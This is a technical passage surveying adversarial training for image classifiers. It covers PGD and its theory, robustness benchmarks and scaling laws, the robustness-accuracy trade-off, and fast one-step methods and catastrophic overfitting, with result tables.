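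Statisticians had used this objective, minimising the worst-case loss, since Abraham Wald's work around 1940, and two papers in November 2015 applied it to neural networks. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) solved the inner problem for a linear approximation of the network. They derived two attacks this way and trained with the slightly weaker one, because the stronger needed a gradient for each of the ten labels. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) derived the objective from robust optimisation, which seeks solutions that stay good when the data are slightly wrong. They thought a full search at every update was impractical, so they took one gradient step and expected this to double the training time. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that a modest number of steps solves the inner problem well enough.

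### Projected gradient descent

Their attack, PGD, is the basic iterative method with a random start:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\big).$$

Each component of $u$ is a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Clipping is the projection under an L-infinity budget because moving each out-of-range pixel back to its limit gives the nearest permitted point. Under an L2 budget, the projection would scale down the whole change instead.

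On CIFAR-10, the training attack took seven steps of two brightness levels each and could change a pixel by at most eight levels. A pixel whose change starts at −8 can therefore reach +6, close to the opposite limit. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, so a change that starts at −0.3 can only reach +0.1, and the starting point matters more. Training ran the attack once per image in each epoch, because the next epoch would use a new random start anyway.

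### What Danskin's theorem permits

The worst change to an image depends on the weights, so the gradient of the worst-case loss might seem to require differentiating through the whole attack. Danskin's theorem makes this unnecessary. If $\phi(\theta)$ is the worst-case loss and a single change $\delta^*$ attains it, then

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Training can attack the image, hold the result fixed and update the weights as usual.

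The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, but in neural networks, units that replace negative values with zero put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues dismiss this problem because training will almost never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, while PGD finds a local one. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This shows that the update lowers the loss at the example PGD found, but not that it lowers the worst-case loss.

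A third difficulty arises when two changes to an image give equally high losses. Suppose the gradients of these losses with respect to two weights are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A step of (−0.1, −0.1), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss by 0.2 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction of descent. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. Exact ties are rare at randomly chosen weights, but minimising the worst-case loss tends to create them, because it pushes the highest loss down until it meets the next highest.

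The practical harm seems small. The loss on attacked images fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. With Latorre and colleagues' corrected update, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training, but the ordinary update still did better on networks with the usual units and batch normalisation. They say current theory cannot explain why.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD solves the inner problem by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the loss dipped between them, so the attack was finding many separate local maxima with similar losses.

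From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that a much higher, isolated peak could exist. The experiment would probably have missed it if fewer than one start in 100,000 led to it. Restarts mattered for some images in their MNIST results, where accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 91.8% with one start to 89.3% with 20.

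### The results

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Steps in training | 40 | 7 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

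The CIFAR-10 network had ten times as many filters per layer as a simpler version. Mądry and colleagues trained both versions in three ways and tested them with the same limit on perturbation size.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
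| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, another case of label leaking, but seven steps of PGD fooled them on every test image. They would have ranked far above the networks trained on PGD if tested only with FGSM. When the allowed perturbation is smaller, a single step comes closer to what PGD finds, so FGSM is a more reasonable attack to train on.

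Mądry and colleagues stress that robust networks need more capacity, because a boundary that avoids a whole box around each image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Their smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training it gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, widening the network mostly recovered clean accuracy that the smaller network had lost in PGD training, adding 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy.

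The MNIST result is partly due to the dataset. The robust network used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters set pixels below a threshold to zero, which removes small changes to a black background and so suits images made of ink and blank paper. Accuracy dropped sharply soon after the perturbation budget passed 0.3. Networks given such filters by hand but not trained adversarially still failed on every test image under PGD.

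### What stronger attacks left of the figures

Mądry's group released networks for the public to attack, so there is an unusually long record of how well they held up. On the leaderboard of *mnist challenge* (2017), the MNIST network started at 89.62% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with 50 restarts. The best entry, from August 2021, lowered that to 88.00%. The CIFAR-10 network started at 47.04%, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) lowered that to 44.03%. Its accuracy was 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

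Gowal and colleagues ran PGD separately towards each wrong label. An ordinary untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong label scores highest at its starting point, even if no allowed perturbation can make that label outscore the correct one. In their simplest example, only one of two wrong labels can outscore the correct one. An ordinary attack with two random starts finds that label 75% of the time, while trying each label in turn always finds it.

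An attack that maximises the loss can also miss errors. Suppose that for one altered image, a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others, while for another it gives the correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55. The first image has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the min-max objective for this reason. They propose separate objectives, with the attacker maximising errors and the defender minimising a loss.

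On MNIST, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. This is consistent with the conjecture, which covers only gradient attacks, but it suggests that the gradients masked a few errors, perhaps because of the thresholds. Still, after years of attempts, accuracy under attack had fallen by less than two points on one dataset and about three on the other, which is strong evidence that most of the robustness was real.

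### The first multi-step runs on ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 recipe takes eight passes per batch and the MNIST recipe takes 41. Increasing training time by such factors looked impractical on ImageNet. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) estimated that training would take over 1,500 days on one TITAN GPU, based on a measurement of two hours for a ten-step attack on the test images. That estimate implies about 900 million attacked images, far more than later runs used.

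Kannan and colleagues had already done it that March by spreading the work over 53 machines, three of them spares, and training took about six days. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) described a larger run in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained for 110 epochs with 30 attack steps, so each batch needed 31 passes. Counting each image separately, that came to about 4.4 billion passes per network. On 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, a 101-layer network took 38 hours and a 152-layer one took 52 hours. Training the 152-layer network therefore used 6,656 GPU-hours, equivalent to about nine months on a single GPU.

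The 152-layer network classified 52.5% of images correctly under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Adding blocks that smooth the network's internal features raised this to 55.7%, and accuracy with the blocks was 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. These attacks aimed for a randomly chosen label, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong label. The runs still showed that multi-step training could work on ImageNet with a hundred GPUs, and other researchers began looking for methods that needed less computation.

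### More data, larger networks and more computation

Networks trained on PGD overfit badly. Their robust accuracy can fall on test images while still rising on training images, which researchers call robust overfitting. Extra training images help. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added half a million unlabelled images to CIFAR-10, using a first classifier to label them, and Croce and Hein measured the resulting network's robust accuracy at 59.53%. By 2023 researchers were training on as many as 50 million images from generative models, and the best robust accuracy had reached 71.07%.

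Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using a ten-step attack that made each update about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They then fitted a formula to the loss. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

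$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Growing the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but nothing removes $E$. Poorer images raise both $E$ and the second term.

According to the fit, if the images are good, network size $N$ and the amount of training data $D$ should increase at roughly the same rate as the computing budget grows. The previous record-holders had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust accuracy with a network less than a third the size of an earlier record-holder's, using the same amount of training computation. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

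Going much further this way looks impractical. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs of the time. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates to roughly a billion times the computation of the best run, but the returns were clearly diminishing.

The team suspected that some of the remaining errors arose because the attack had changed what the image showed. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and the team judged that 727 no longer showed their original class. Some had become fairly clear pictures of something else. If people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. But the three people also mislabelled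 more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, which makes the agreement less striking. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49%.

The current record adds a step after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took Bartoldson and colleagues' network and changed how it handles each internal channel, a grid of values that one filter produces. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, they replace a value $a$ with

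$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The flat band removes small variations around the mean, and with them part of the attacker's influence. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, and the same step raised the best ImageNet network from 59.56% to 62.12% at a budget of 4/255. The band also has zero gradient, so some of the gain might come from weakening the attack. AutoAttack reduces this risk, but doesn't remove it, by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

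According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), these were still the best figures in RobustBench in July 2026, and none of the ranking's CIFAR-10 entries dated from after 2024. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen by 31 points in nine years, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels could still fool the best network on a quarter of the test images.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

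PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the L-infinity budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Many of the robust models had also trained on extra images that the ordinary networks lacked, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy by more than these averages.

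Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In a similar example, one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, matches the label ($y = \pm 1$) 95% of the time, and 900 weak features are each normally distributed with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can change each weak feature's mean to $-0.1y$, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign under this attack, but a classifier that uses it alone is only 95% accurate. Their theorem shows that any classifier with 99.87% clean accuracy gets less than 3% right under attack. The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust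 features.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues tested whether real images are like this by measuring the distances between differently labelled images. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, even the closest pairs were more than twice the usual budget apart. The boxes around them therefore don't overlap, and some classifier could label every image in the dataset correctly with or without an attack. The researchers attributed the loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find such a classifier or to generalise from the training images.

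Results since 2017 suggest that much of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable, as Yang argued. Between Mądry's released network and Bartoldson's, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy from 44.04% to 73.71%. More data and larger networks could not have improved both if the early loss had been unavoidable. However, the separation between existing examples does not establish that a network can be both accurate and robust on new images, and Bartoldson and colleagues' altered pictures show that a change within the budget can sometimes alter what people see.

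The trade-off is easy to reproduce with the data and network held fixed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that increasing a single training parameter raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy on two network designs. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) tried to reduce the trade-off by choosing a separate budget for each training image, but training its 152-layer ImageNet network took 94 hours on 128 GPUs. Among the CIFAR-10 models ranked at the L-infinity budget, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary classifier's clean accuracy, trailing it by 4.27 points in Bunzel's comparison. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

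## Cutting the cost of adversarial training, 2019 onwards

Training on a seven-step attack takes eight passes per batch, seven of them only to alter the images. From 2019, several groups tried to get the same robustness with far fewer passes. Some looked for ways to reuse gradients, and others went back to one-step training and tried to find out why it had failed.

### Free adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses only one of the two gradients that each backpropagation can produce. Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both. At each pass the program computes the two gradients at the altered image $x+\delta$ and then makes two updates:

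$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate, and both gradients use the weights from before the update.

Each pass gives only one attack step, so the program trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, and the change to each image builds up over these replays. To compensate, it goes through the dataset $N/m$ times instead of $N$, so each image still gets $N$ passes, as in ordinary training. Training with $K$-step PGD would take $N(K+1)$ passes per image.

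The program never resets $\delta$, so the first replay of each batch uses a change computed for the previous batch's images. With $m=1$, no image would ever get a change computed for it. With a large $m$, the network trains on the same few images many times in a row, but this did limited harm. Networks trained with 16 replays and no attack were still more accurate on clean images than a PGD-trained one.

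Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested it against 20-step PGD with ten restarts. They do not say what hardware their training times refer to.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.8% | 40.7% | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
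| Free, $m=10$ | 83.9% | 45.9% | 785 |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |

On ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer network in about two days on one machine with four P100 GPUs. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 and $m=4$, the network correctly classified 64.4% of clean images and 43.4% of images attacked with 100 steps of PGD. Training took about 200 GPU-hours. Xie and colleagues had used 6,656, although for a deeper network and a perturbation budget eight times as large.

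Free training did less well than PGD in the one direct ImageNet comparison. At 4/255, a network trained on two-step PGD reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the free network. The PGD network was also about four points more accurate on clean images, but took 3.5 times as long to train. Shafahi and colleagues call the PGD result only slightly better and note that a 152-layer free network almost closes the gap. But the deeper network takes 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller free one. That is about 120 hours, compared with 174 for two-step PGD, so most of the time saving is lost.

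### Restricting the inner steps to the first layer

*You Only Propagate Once* (2019), or YOPO for short, makes the attack itself need fewer passes. While the weights are fixed, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains, the change to the image interacts directly only with the first layer. The rest of the network receives only that layer's output, $Z_1$. By the chain rule,

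$$\nabla_\delta L = J_1(x+\delta)^{\top} p, \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_1},$$

where $J_1$ is the table of derivatives of the first layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. Computing $p$ takes a full pass, but $J_1$ involves one layer. YOPO computes $p$ once, holds it fixed for several small steps, and then refreshes it. The version called YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes with three steps after each. If the first layer is a plain convolution, $J_1$ never changes, so those three steps all point the same way and amount to one longer step.

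YOPO reached 44.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with five full passes and 38.2% with three. Its best result on a wider network was 47.98%, about the same as the 48.03% that Shafahi and colleagues reached with free training.

### FGSM from a random start

Wong and colleagues wondered why free training worked at all, since each of its attack steps is a full-sized FGSM step and FGSM training was supposed to fail. One difference was that free training starts from a leftover change instead of from the clean image. They guessed that any start away from the clean image would do, and dropped the replays:

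$$\delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(u + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+u, y))\big), \qquad u \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n.$$

This method takes two passes per batch. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues compared it over ten random seeds with Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 random-step training, which fixed the size of the random step at half the budget. The 2017 version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy and varied widely from seed to seed, while the new one averaged 86.2% and hardly varied.

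The CIFAR-10 runs used an 18-layer network, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. The evaluation attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's change | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12 |
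| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.9% | 40.4% | 9 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 8/255 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | – | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

For early stopping, the program runs a five-step PGD attack on one training batch and halts training when accuracy under this attack suddenly drops. This preserves much of the robustness, but the resulting network is only about 71% accurate on clean images.

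According to the paper's abstract, training with FGSM from a random start is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues published for PGD. When both methods used the same schedule and network, though, PGD's robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher.

The robustness was real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues took two small networks, one trained with FGSM and one with PGD, and checked every permitted change at a budget of 0.1 using an exact solver, which gradient masking cannot affect. They proved 96.8% of test digits safe for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network.

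### How much of the speed came from the attack

Wong and colleagues also timed how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, all on the same GPU.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, $m=8$, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, seven steps, fast training | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
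| Free, $m=8$, fast training | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, fast training | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Training became about 780 times faster from the first row to the last. A factor of 284 came from changes unrelated to the attack, since PGD training gained it too. Within that factor, a learning rate that rises steadily and then falls back to zero cut the number of epochs by a factor of 20. A smaller network and half-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, cut the time per epoch by the remaining factor of about 14. The CIFAR-10 figures do not separate the effects of the smaller network and half precision.

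Replacing PGD with FGSM contributed a factor of 2.8 to the speedup. An FGSM epoch takes two passes instead of eight, so it should be four times as fast, and the measured ratio is 4.1. But FGSM needed 15 epochs where PGD needed 10. Free training was no faster than PGD because it gained less from the new schedule. The 45% target favors the weaker attacks, since PGD could have reached 50%.

Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. With perturbations of up to 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12.1 hours, and free training reached 43.3% in 52.2 hours. At 4/255, FGSM training reached 30.2% and free training 31.1% in the same times, and free training was five points more accurate on clean images. Half precision alone cut free training to 38.8 hours. Most of the remaining difference comes from the FGSM training schedule, which ran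 for 15 epochs instead of 92 and began with small images.

In the one ImageNet comparison that held the schedule and the number of passes about equal, free training reached 27.8% at 4/255, against 30.2% for FGSM. The choice of attack therefore seems to make a difference of a couple of percentage points there, though nobody had tuned the schedule for free training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with plain FGSM becomes more robust for many epochs, then loses all of that robustness within one. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

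Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been an adequate attack.

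Anyone who monitors only accuracy against the training attack will think that training has suddenly started to go very well. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained such a network, saving it every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took 75 batches. In measurements taken at wider intervals, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Even under a three-step PGD attack with small steps, measured robust accuracy was 86% after the collapse.

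The end state is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) make the same connection in *Make Some Noise*. They note that the loss of a collapsed network has peaks very close to the clean image, which mislead FGSM, and that the 2017 paper had already reported such peaks. Tramèr and colleagues had studied finished networks, while the training curves show that a network can be robust for most of its training and still end up there.

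When training collapses depends on the perturbation size, the network and the length of training. Training an 18-layer ResNet with plain FGSM works at 6/255 but collapses at 8/255. Training VGG-16, an older design, worked at 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapse, at larger perturbation sizes.

### Why a random start only delays the collapse

With a random start and the recommended step of $1.25\varepsilon$, training works up to 9/255 on CIFAR-10. At 10/255, robust accuracy is zero again.

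Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it moves some pixels by less than $\varepsilon$. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the network could learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD so that it, too, always moved every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$. The resulting network had 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD.

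Their own explanation is that a random start makes the change shorter. Part of the gradient step only cancels the random start, and clipping cuts off more. For $n$ pixel values, the average squared L2 length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = n\Big(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\Big).$$

At $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ this is $0.79\,n\varepsilon^2$, so a typical change is 0.89 times as long as an FGSM change. FGSM's straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as a random start at a budget of 8/255. With early stopping, the two reached 45.4% and 45.6%, while plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached 36.4%. On this account, a random start shortens the change by about 11% whatever the budget, so a large enough budget still makes the change too long for the approximation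 to hold.

The shorter changes produced by a random start don't fully explain the results, however. At 9/255, changes with a random start are as long as plain FGSM's at 8/255. Training with plain FGSM collapses at that length, but training with the random start doesn't. The test with PGD is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that a multi-step attack can do without variety but leaves open whether a one-step attack can.

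### GradAlign

FGSM finds the worst change exactly when the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby. In the network they saw collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

They found the same pattern in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which greatly amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. When they set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 back to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find particular filters that caused the collapse, although He and colleagues later traced much of one collapse to a single channel.

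Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misaligned gradients to the loss on FGSM examples:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n.$$

The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, not their size. Because the penalty itself contains gradients, each weight update has to differentiate through a backpropagation. Training therefore took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. It needed roughly six passes per batch, as many as PGD with five steps.

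GradAlign prevented the collapse, even at 32/255. At 16/255, it gave 28.9% robust accuracy over five seeds, compared with zero for FGSM, with or without a random start, and 33.2% for ten-step PGD. It is harder to recommend at 8/255, where it reached 47.6% and two-step PGD reached 48.4% with about half the computation.

### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues went back to the random start and found the weak point in the clipping. Suppose the budget is eight levels, the random start moves a pixel by +6 and the gradient step adds another +8. Clipping cuts the total of 14 back to 8, so the gradient has contributed only 2. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a way of varying the training images and leaves the result unclipped:

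$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)), \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-k, k]^n.$$

The usual settings are $\alpha = \varepsilon$ and $k = 2\varepsilon$, so a pixel can change by up to three times the budget $\varepsilon$ during training. The method still takes two passes.

N-FGSM doesn't fit well with the explanation based on length, because its changes are typically 1.53 times as long as FGSM's and training still doesn't collapse. de Jorge and colleagues also showed that longer steps need stronger noise. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave 0%. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, as GradAlign does with an explicit penalty. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached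 nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign step by step until only noise on the image was left.

The next table gives de Jorge and colleagues' robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts at the perturbation budget used in training. It also gives training compute relative to plain FGSM training.

| Training | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
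|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 1 | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Free | 1.6 | 62.5% | 46.0% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, two steps | 1.5 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 67.1% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD, ten steps | 5.5 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign with a third of the compute. At perturbation budgets below about 6/255, most of the methods perform about equally well, and plain FGSM already worked.

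Both remedies need some tuning. On a wider network at 16/255, N-FGSM needed twice the usual noise, and a longer training run with GradAlign collapsed until the researchers tripled $\lambda$.

Results on ImageNet conflict, and it is still unclear why. With perturbations of up to 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training from a random start collapsed after three epochs, to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 16.5% from a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that repeating such runs over many seeds would take too much computation, so chance may account for some of the difference.

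### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since proposed many remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training. One method it lists uses reinforcement learning to choose step sizes.

Newer explanations mostly describe the collapse in different terms. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* links it to input gradients that concentrate in a few pixels, and replaces the sign step with one that accounts for this concentration. With the ordinary FGSM step, the same training recipe collapsed on one of three seeds. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, with its score for such features dropping to 2.1. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden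 Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that makes a network output a chosen label. This comparison fits the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016.

In a November 2026 paper, Pan looked at the weights instead, keeping a running average of recent ones during training. The averaged network stayed robust (44 to 46%) while the current one collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the drift barely changes the training loss, so training on that loss cannot correct it.

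This is hard to reconcile with the earlier curves, in which accuracy under the training attack doubled at the collapse. That doubling should lower the training loss a good deal. Pan used label smoothing, which trains the model towards deliberately uncertain labels and may hide some of the drop.

The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of the four with resets enabled. However, only one of those four triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. On one seed, a threshold of ten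 points triggered it an epoch later than a threshold of eight, and the network finished at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too.

### Whether one-step training has caught up

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same networks with more than twenty methods for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with Pan's later result in the last row. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

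| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| Free | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
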